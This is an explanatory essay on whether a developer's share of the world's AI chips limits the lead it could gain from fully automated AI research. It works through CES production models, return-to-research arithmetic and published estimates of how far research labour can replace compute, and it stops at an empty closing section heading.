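# Does a lab's share of the world's computing power limit how far automated AI research can carry it ahead?

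## Why a lab's share of the world's chips might limit its lead

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to help build new ones by writing code, running tests and interpreting the results. In time, these systems may do all of the research, from choosing a question to training the finished model. A company that reached that point before its rivals could copy its AI researchers at will. The size of its lead would depend partly on computer chips, because AI research uses a great many of them and no company has most of the world's supply.

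*Compute* is the capacity of these chips to do calculations. Analysts measure it in operations or in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s (a standard AI processor) that would have the same total peak speed. A developer's *compute share* is the fraction of the world's working AI compute that it can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, estimates in its newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's share was roughly 10 to 15% at the end of 2025.

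### A lead that compounds

The worry starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research make models smarter or more efficient. Smarter models are better researchers, and more efficient ones let the company run more researchers on the same chips, so the next improvement comes sooner. But ideas also tend to get harder to find, which slows the loop. Economists measure the balance between these effects with the *return to research*, or r, which is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from one percent more research effort. Once AI does all the research, a one percent gain in efficiency amounts to one percent more research effort, so each round of improvement leads to a larger one if r is above 1 and a smaller one if r is below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the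 loop could well overcome diminishing returns. They use *software intelligence explosion* to mean accelerating progress that comes from AI-made improvements in software while the stock of chips stays the same.

A company can pull away from its rivals without a software explosion. Suppose two developers start level, but the leader has automated its research and makes its algorithms ten times as efficient each year, while the follower manages a factor of three. The leader's algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as the follower's after one year, 11 times after two and 37 times after three. If automated research also raises the leader's rate of progress each year, the gap grows even faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expected a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or one country. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026),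 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raised a similar concern that a small gap in technical skill between developers that begin close together could become a large gap in capability and power.

### Abundant thought, scarce chips

Sceptics accept that *cognitive labour*, meaning research thinking and coding by people or AI systems, will become abundant, but they argue that machine learning also depends on experiments. Researchers can seldom work out by reasoning alone whether a change to a model will help, so they train a model with the change and see how it performs. Training takes chips, and making more copies of an AI researcher does not add any. Making experiments more efficient helps only for a while. Once they are as efficient as the developer can make them, each new idea still takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows if the stock of chips stays constant.

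Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that if research needs both thought and experiments, an acceleration driven by software lasts only until compute runs short. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought doubts this. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he concluded that there is a good chance compute will not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages.

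Both were writing about the pace of AI progress as a whole. A limit on one company's lead also depends on the fact that its rivals buy chips in the same markets. If a developer's progress depends mainly on chips, and its competitors can get chips from the same suppliers, its lead can grow only about as large as its lead in chip purchases.

Anthropic, which has gone a long way towards automating its research, provides some support for the sceptics' premise. Its essay *When AI builds itself* describes research in which writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still require compute. The essay attributes large-scale progress mostly to tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon it gets results. Anthropic also lists chip fabrication and the electricity grid among the things that could stall AI progress, though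 it thinks a stall is unlikely.

### What the chips are for

A developer uses *training compute* to produce a final model, *experiment compute* to test research ideas (often by training and comparing smaller models), and *inference compute* to run finished models, including those that do research. Cunningham and colleagues model the three separately because a shortage of any one could hold up the others.

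Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest went into experiments. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders do not know the starting share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on running these models was still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

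Automated researchers also need chips. In a simple model of full automation from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, research effort equals the stock of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems that run on it. A leader can enlarge its workforce only by adding chips or by reducing the compute each researcher needs, and a chip running a researcher can't also run that researcher's experiments. The model leaves experiments out, and Epoch AI warned that this might make an explosion look too easy, because better software elsewhere might not reduce the compute that experiments need.

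Some experiments also have to be big. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho repeats a remark by Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The opposite also happens. Ho thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time, yet such training became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. For this reason, much of the debate is about the *near-frontier experiment*, a test run close in size to the largest training runs of its time. Davidson's example is a run that takes 1% of a lab's compute, and the lab's compute limits how many runs of that size it can do, however many researchers it has.

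### Cooks and ovens

Whether extra thought can make up for missing chips depends on how the two combine in production, as with cooks and ovens in a bakery. Suppose a bakery has five ovens that each bake twenty loaves an hour. Until there is enough dough to keep every oven full, another cook means more bread. After that, another cook adds nothing, and output stays at a hundred loaves an hour until the bakery buys another oven. Cooks and ovens are *complements* here because each needs the other, and the scarce one limits output. If customers would just as happily eat salad, which needs no oven, extra cooks could keep adding to sales with the ovens full, and cooks and ovens would be *substitutes*.

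Most real cases lie in between. Spare cooks can pack the trays better, pull a spoiled batch out early, or test a new recipe on one roll instead of a full tray. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding cooks alone can raise output only up to a limit. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no such limit. Growth economists usually build σ into a CES function, a production formula that holds it constant.

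The analogy leaves out the possibility that cooks invent a dough that bakes in half the time, so that five ovens do the work of ten. AI researchers constantly make gains of this kind. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Davidson thinks this undercuts the sceptics' argument, which assumed that an essential input stayed fixed. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier, and that their number does not rise, because the frontier moves too.

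### The arithmetic of a lead

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures such gains by how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. If it doubles, the same capability takes half the compute. For example, Cunningham and colleagues write that, thanks to better algorithms, matching GPT-2's performance at predicting text took about 700 times less training time in 2026 than in 2019. The term also covers gains from better training data. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with 100,000 chips and a tenfold gain in efficiency can train a model that would have needed a million chips before.

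From these definitions follows an identity that holds for any leader and any follower:

leader's effective compute ÷ follower's effective compute = (leader's compute share ÷ follower's compute share) × (leader's algorithmic efficiency ÷ follower's algorithmic efficiency)

Comparing two labs' shares of the world's chips gives the same ratio as comparing their chip counts, because the world total cancels out. A boom in chip production therefore doesn't widen a lead unless the leader gets more than its old share of the new chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by December 2027, with a factor of about ten coming from growth in the world's stock and a factor of about four from a larger share of it. Only the factor of four would widen the company's lead over a rival whose share held steady.

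If a leader has 15% of the world's compute, a follower has 10%, and the leader's algorithms are four times as efficient, the leader has six times the follower's effective compute (1.5 × 4). But everyone else combined holds 85% of the world's compute. If their algorithms are as good as the follower's, the leader has about 0.7 times their effective compute (15 × 4 / 85). To match them, its algorithms would have to be about 5.7 times as efficient as theirs. A leader with 10% of the world's compute would need a ninefold advantage, one with 20% a fourfold advantage, and one with half no advantage.

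The right comparison depends on what the lead is for. The owners of the other 85% of the world's chips do not act as a bloc, and many of those chips are not used for frontier AI. Meta, for instance, uses a good part of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. But the rest of the world could buy or redirect chips if it became alarmed.

The identity sets no limit on the efficiency edge. If that edge grows from fourfold to fortyfold, the same 15% of chips counts for seven times as much as everyone else's combined. A fixed share therefore limits a lead only if something keeps the edge small. Leaks could do that, but they have little to do with the leader's chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a breakthrough can reach poorer labs through gossip, through researchers who change jobs, or through rivals who reconstruct it from public information. The argument from compute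 share requires that chips themselves limit the edge, and it rests on four claims.

### Four claims the argument needs

A lab's share of the world's chips might limit its lead if thought cannot replace enough experiments. Researchers disagree about whether it can, and nobody has measured this well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, describes two possibilities. Careful experimental design might substitute for compute, or ideas might eventually need compute to test them, however good the thinking is. Forethought leans towards the first and lists ways to use less compute, such as extrapolating from small runs and stopping unpromising ones early. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson says the answer depends on whether improvements found in small models carry over to large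 ones. If the most valuable advances show their worth only at large scale, even millions of clever automated researchers will have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

The argument also assumes that a leader cannot buy most of the chips. A lab with a 15% share now may gain a larger one if its research succeeds. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which in turn produces more capable AI. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic already increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. If automated research sped up this loop, the leader's share of compute would grow along with its efficiency edge, and the two advantages would multiply.

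Better algorithms may only partly make up for a small share of the world's chips. A developer that needed a hundredth of its rivals' compute for the same result would be less limited by its share, but Ho suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more the more compute a developer trains with. A developer that found a better algorithm but had a fixed stock of chips would then get only part of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms can improve indefinitely, but capability stops rising once there is too little training compute to exploit the improvements. They add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, and that researchers short of chips might have looked for other kinds.

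Finally, the argument works only if dominance requires a large share. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If that means outweighing all of them combined, the leader in the example falls short with its 0.7. But if the leader only needs to be far ahead of each rival separately, or to reach one dangerous capability a few months before anyone else, a sixfold lead over the nearest follower might be enough, even with only 15% of the world's chips.

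## Growth models in which compute stays fixed

Economists have built several models in which a lab's stock of chips stays fixed while its supply of automated researchers grows. They mostly wanted to know whether progress would keep accelerating. The same models can also show how far one lab could pull ahead of another, which depends heavily on how easily research labour can replace compute.

### A ceiling on research effort

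Let K be the compute a lab has for research, L its cognitive labour, and Y the research effort that the two produce together. The CES function combines them as follows:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight on compute, α, lies between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). If a lab today has K = 1 and L = 1, its effort is also 1.

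If K stays fixed and ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, because L^ρ is 1 divided by an ever larger number. That leaves [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ), which equals K·α^(1/ρ). Effort can approach this ceiling but never pass it. With α = 0.5 and K = 1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 when ρ is −0.2 and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, when ρ is −0.4. At ρ = 0 the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^α·L^(1−α), and effort has no ceiling.

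Davidson's note for Forethought used this formula to reconstruct the sceptics' case, with Y as the speed of software progress. Erdil and Barnett had pointed to a study of US manufacturing that put σ at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4. They argued that complementarity this strong would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15. The table gives the ceiling for several values of ρ, and the most effort that a lab with 1.5 times as much compute could reach.

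| ρ | σ | Ceiling with K = 1 | Ceiling with K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 48 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 152 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |

Effort also gets close to a low ceiling with less labour than it needs to get close to a high one. At ρ = −0.4, where the ceiling is 5.7, a thousand times today's labour raises effort to 4.9. At ρ = −0.2, where the ceiling is 32, the same labour raises effort to 10, and even a hundred thousand times today's labour raises it to only 20.

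The ceilings also depend on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put that weight at about two thirds, which lowers the ceilings from 32 to 7.6 and from 5.7 to 2.8.

### From effort to a lead

Suppose, as before, that a leader has 15% of the world's compute and a follower has 10%, so the leader has 1.5 times as much. If the leader has unlimited AI labour and the follower still relies on today's human staff, the leader's effort is at most 48 times the follower's at ρ = −0.2, and at most 8.5 times at ρ = −0.4. Once the follower also has abundant AI labour, both labs reach their ceilings, which are proportional to their compute, K, and the ratio of their efforts falls to 1.5.

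Effort turns into better algorithms over time. A standard equation for this is

dA/dt = θA^φ·Y^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and θ a constant. The exponent φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as A rises, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θY^λ/A^(1−φ). If the leader's effort is always k times the follower's, the two growth rates are equal when the leader's efficiency is k^(λ/(1−φ)) times the follower's. With a smaller edge than that the leader grows faster, and with a larger one it grows more slowly, so the edge settles at k^r, where r = λ/(1−φ) is the return to research.

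With k = 1.5, the leader's edge in efficiency settles at 1.5 if r is 1 and at 2.25 if r is 2. Multiplying by its 1.5-fold edge in chips gives the leader 2.25 or 3.4 times the follower's effective compute. But the leader would have only 0.26 or 0.4 times the effective compute of the other 85% of the world's chips if they ran algorithms as good as the follower's, so the argument from compute share holds in this case.

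It is less secure while the follower is still catching up. In an example with r = 1 and λ = 1, both labs start with A = 1, and human researchers would double A in the first year. The leader has unlimited AI labour from the start, and the follower gets it a year later. At ρ = −0.4, the leader's algorithms are 4.7 times as good as the follower's after one year and 2.3 times as good after two. At ρ = −0.2, they are 24.5 times as good after one year and 2.9 times as good after two.

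At ρ = −0.4, a year's head start gives the leader 0.84 times the rest of the world's effective compute. At ρ = −0.2, it gives the leader 4.3 times as much as the rest of the world, but only half as much a year later. The first result is sensitive to r, since with r = 2 the same head start would give the leader 1.8 times as much as the rest of the world. A fixed share of compute keeps the eventual lead small in all these cases, but the leader may not need a lasting lead if it can act within the year.

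### When growth explodes

These examples simply gave the leader unlimited labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu derive the labour from the algorithms. They suppose that an AI system can do everything a human researcher does and takes c units of compute to run. A lab with inference compute K_inf can then run A·K_inf/c copies. They hold every kind of compute fixed and ask when A grows explosively. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

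- σ below 1: φ > 1
- σ equal to 1: φ + (1−α)λ > 1
- σ above 1: φ + λ > 1

With σ below 1, effort has a ceiling, so growth can speed up only if each improvement makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant staff of human researchers would then produce an explosion too. With σ equal to 1, effort grows with the number of copies raised to the power 1−α, where α is the weight of compute, and growth speeds up if (1−α)r > 1. This requires r to exceed 2 if α is one half, and 3 if α is two thirds, which is Ho and Whitfill's figure. With σ above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to the number of copies, and r only has to exceed 1.

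In that last case, a head start can outweigh any difference in share. Efficiency follows an equation of the form dA/dt = bA^(φ+λ), with an exponent above 1, and reaches infinity at a finite date. More compute raises b and brings that date forward, but as the leader approaches its date, the ratio between its efficiency and that of a rival with a later date grows without bound. If λ is 0.6 and the leader would take twelve months to reach its date, a follower with twice the chips, starting from the same level, would progress about 1.5 times as fast and take about eight months. The leader would still get there first if the follower started more than about four months later.

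No real algorithm becomes infinitely efficient, so a lead of this kind would end when the leader ran out of improvements. Easy substitution (σ above 1) also does not guarantee an explosion. If r is below 1, the leader's advantage in algorithms settles at the compute ratio raised to the power r/(1−r). For a leader with 1.5 times the compute, that is a factor of about 5 if r is 0.8 and about 38 if r is 0.9. The lead still depends on relative compute, but at these values of r a modest compute advantage produces a much larger algorithmic one.

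### Chips or experiments?

The CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment. The equation for dA/dt comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, which follows a stock of ideas over time. The two can be combined by using the CES function to calculate the effort term in Jones's equation. The combined model can include a feedback that Whitfill and Wu leave out, in which better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need.

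Suppose a 1% gain in A makes each research chip u% more productive and gives the lab v% more AI labour. In the Cobb-Douglas case, growth explodes when φ + λ[αu + (1−α)v] is above 1. Setting u = 0 and v = 1 gives Whitfill and Wu's condition. If u and v are both 1, doubling A doubles both inputs and so doubles effort, whatever the value of σ. The condition is then φ + λ > 1, even if compute and labour are strict complements.

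Whitfill and Wu also have a variant in which this feedback disappears. They replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments:

E = x·K_res/K_tra

K_res is research compute, K_tra is the compute used in the lab's frontier training runs, and x measures how well researchers extrapolate from small tests. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run as from the frontier run itself, x is 1,000. Better algorithms increase the effective size of K_res and K_tra by the same factor, so the effect cancels out.

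Extra chips can also leave E unchanged. Suppose a lab has 50 units of compute for research and 50 for training, and buys another 50. If it splits them evenly, E doesn't change, and the lab gets a bigger model but no faster research into algorithms. If it puts all 50 into research, E doubles. A leader that uses its larger share to train larger models therefore has no more research effort than a follower that splits its chips in the same proportion, and k is 1 instead of 1.5 once both have abundant AI labour.

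A leader might avoid this by not training larger models for a while and holding capability steady. It could then shrink K_tra as its algorithms improved, and E would rise in step with A. A lab that is well ahead can do this more easily than one trying to catch up, though it would be learning about models only as capable as last year's.

Better extrapolation from small runs could also ease the compute limit. Whitfill and Wu keep x constant, which in effect assumes that AI researchers extrapolate no better than people do. If the AIs learned to get the same information from runs a tenth of the size, E would rise tenfold with no new chips. Whether they can depends on how well improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, a question Henry Josephson raised for Epoch AI. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1 depending on whether they count chips or near-frontier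 experiments.

### Davidson's case against the ceiling

Davidson doubts that ceilings as low as 6, or even 30, apply to AI research. The estimates behind them often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an automated lab might raise it a thousandfold or more. In his note for Forethought, he calls extrapolating that far "truly heroic". He adds that studies over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero. Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks. A sceptic can reply that substitution might instead get harder outside the observed range, once the easy savings are gone, and that finding new ways to do research may itself take experiments.

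The estimates also describe firms that hire more workers of the same kind, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab matched its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six, which would exceed a ceiling of 5.7 even before counting any increase in numbers or speed. But if greater intelligence only increases L, the formula's ceiling still applies, however large L gets. Smarter researchers could exceed it only by learning more from each experiment. They seem likely to do so to some degree, but eight guesses are weak evidence of how much.

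Sceptics discount experiments that use less compute because they think only near-frontier ones count. Davidson disagrees, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it has not. A sceptic might reply that a lab learns mostly from its own runs, so we should count the near-frontier experiments each lab can run instead of the world total. A lab that spent more on research each year could have kept that number steady while its training runs grew.

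The version of the model that counts chips fits the historical record less well. CES with a negative ρ also caps what a fixed staff can achieve with more compute. Compute has grown far faster than the number of researchers, so this version implies that labs should by now have little use for more of it, yet they keep buying it. The near-frontier version avoids this problem because labs need more compute each year just to keep E constant.

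Davidson argues further that abundant labour could, for example, optimise every part of the training process, while a washing-machine factory offers few comparable opportunities. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, though he grants that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He also objects that CES is a "weakest link" formula, while a lab may need only one route to better AI that uses few chips, such as better training data or better tools around existing models.

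Cunningham and colleagues make an argument that counters this last point, although they did not write it as a reply. If AI improves some algorithms and not others, and total compute use is the sum of what each group needs, progress speeds up briefly and then stalls because of the algorithms AI has not improved. Some kinds of improvement also have limited room. For instance, the code that runs a model's calculations on a chip may already be 50% efficient, in which case its efficiency can at most double.

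Davidson also repeats a toy argument that the ceiling can't hold with infinitely many AI researchers, because they could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. This would hardly help a lab short of chips, because its AI researchers also run on chips and would almost certainly need more compute to do the arithmetic than the experiment itself would.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He argues that values in this range give similar results while AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution, but very different results once it reaches about a hundred thousand times. The results already differ by a factor of three at a thousandfold increase in labour, which speeds progress up 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, there will be a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as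 at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. A lead requires a much smaller increase, since a lab with 15% of the world's compute would match everyone else's combined effective compute if it were 5.7 times as efficient. A bottleneck that binds only after several tenfold increases would therefore come too late to prevent the lead.

### How fast and how far

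Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after full automation. Compute stays fixed and σ is 1, so there is no CES ceiling. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each equally capable but thinking 30 times as fast. With compute and labour weighted equally and λ at 0.6, the extra copies speed up software progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking 5.5 times, for a total of about 15. Faster thinking has the larger effect because, unlike extra copies, it does not add duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden also drew on surveys, and settled on an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. In the CES formula, the same 900-fold increase in labour would give a speed-up of about 10 at ρ = −0.2 and just under 5 at ρ = −0.4, so their median does not depend on labour substituting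 easily for compute.

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the return to cognitive labour alone. For this they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and raised it to 4, because better algorithms also make models more capable and because improvements after the main training run count too. They then lowered it to 3 because, with compute fixed, the number of experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find new kinds of algorithm. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because returns worsen as software improves.

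The simulations also assume that software can improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion (10^6 to 10^16) before it reaches its limits, and that returns fall steadily along the way. In about 60% of the simulations, AI makes as much progress in one year as it would in more than three years at recent rates. In about 20%, it makes more than ten years' worth.

Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a factor of 1,000. With chips fixed, all of that growth has to come from software. A follower whose software improved at the recent rate would gain a factor of about 3 in the same year, leaving the leader with a software advantage of roughly 300 times. A leader with 15% of the world's compute would then have more than fifty times the effective compute of everyone else combined. If these simulations are roughly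 right, a small share of compute hardly limits a lab's lead over a rival that is a year late.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Their estimate of how far software is from its limits is largely guesswork, and setting σ to 1 rules out by assumption the ceiling the sceptics have in mind. Davidson thinks that value is probably a bit too high.

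The time it takes to train new models could slow a leading lab even if its supply of chips did not. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson name the months needed to train each new generation as the other main obstacle, alongside fixed compute. The simulations include a variant in which the lab uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs, and the broad result still holds.

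### If only experiments matter

At the other extreme, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. As they acknowledge, this assumption rules out a software-only explosion. They apply the model to the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, which in the model makes their growth rates proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. Under OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, time horizons in the model reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

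This assumption is the strictest possible form of the argument that a lab's share of compute limits its lead. It implies that automating research gives the leader no advantage, even during a head start. A lab with 1.5 times a rival's experiment compute ends up with algorithms only 1.5^r times as efficient.

Whitfill and colleagues test one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same but training compute varies, and time horizons rise with compute roughly as the model predicts. This supports the link from training compute to capability, but it doesn't test whether labour matters for research. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and find that the main result still holds if labour and compute grow at similar rates. Automation would make those rates diverge, because AI labour could multiply while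 the number of chips barely changed.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. They ask how strongly a gain in efficiency feeds back into further gains at present, and express the answer as a product of three elasticities, each giving the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

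When the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or compute. A bottleneck lowers one of the terms. For example, if experiments are scarce, a more capable AI adds less to research effort, so the middle term shrinks.

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and put the third term at 6.5. The product then passes 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

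To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with AI, which is about 9% a point over those 16 points. The survey answers probably overstate the gain, so the true figure may be even lower, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

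A different estimate of algorithmic progress could close the gap between 9% and 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all sources of gains are included. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below their estimate of the actual response. But research inputs have probably grown faster since labs began running coding models on a large scale, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

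A loop below the threshold can still widen a lead. With their central numbers the product is about 0.56, so each 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.56%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A leader with this loop would get more than twice the percentage gain in efficiency that a rival without it would get from the same growth in staff and chips.

### Efficiency and capability

All these models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks that all need doing. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that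 AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can do.

An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by people limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a lab that has automated half of them can raise its research output at most sixfold, however many chips it has. At 90% automation, the limit is several hundredfold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the workforce of AI researchers does not grow.

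Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The return for capability, estimated from the growth of METR's time horizons, is 3.45. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

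This makes chips matter differently than they do under the CES ceiling, because a leader with little inference compute starts with few AI researchers. But Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so a lab could meet both conditions and still run short of chips for experiments.

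## Statistical estimates of how far research labour can replace compute

No lab has yet combined a fixed stock of chips with nearly unlimited research labour, so nobody has seen where progress would level off. Economists usually estimate σ from how firms respond to prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a lab that can easily replace researchers with chips shifts its budget heavily towards chips, while a lab that needs them in fixed proportions hardly changes its mix of the two.

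Suppose a lab wants a certain amount of research effort for the least money. It will hire people and rent chips until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of effort. With a CES function, this gives

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is average pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope σ. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute and σ is 0.5, the lab uses 1.4 times as much compute per person, and staff take up more of its budget than before. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much compute per person, and staff take up less. So if labs spend a growing share of their money on compute while compute gets cheaper, the two are substitutes.

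### Four labs, 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu applied this method to AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and run through 2024. Each observation is one firm in one year. They report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25.

| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
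|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of all employees |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, summed by firm and year | A year without a major release matches the year before |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024 held for every firm and year |
| Pay | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
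| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices per operation for the chips each firm probably used | Renting costs about as much as owning |

With a separate constant for each firm, the regression gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Whitfill and Wu then replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which adds a term for training compute:

ln(K_res/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln(K_tra) + constant

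This version gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In theory σ can't be negative, because a firm would then use less of whatever became cheaper. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

Once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the underlying data, the standard error grows to 0.66 for the estimate of 2.58 and to 0.42 for the other. Both estimates are still more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. A value of 2.58 implies no ceiling on research effort. If the true value were instead two standard errors above the lower estimate, research effort could still rise to only about seven times today's level, assuming compute and labour have equal weight.

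### One trend, two readings

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as firms do when an input is a substitute for labour. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If a unit of compute costs a tenth as much as before and a frontier run uses a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at 1% of frontier scale costs ten times as much as it used to. In this reading, labs spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as firms do when an input is a complement to labour.

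Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. The one that counts chips has better data, but they argue that if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. This test is weaker than it looks because research compute in their data is always a third of training compute, so adding training compute controls for a large part of what the regression is meant to explain. The estimate could easily have changed even if counting chips was correct.

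The same assumption undermines the near-frontier estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run is the same for every lab in every year, so the regression has no variation in that number to use. The estimate relies only on how headcount moved with pay and chip prices for a given amount of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed much over time.

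### Testing the estimates

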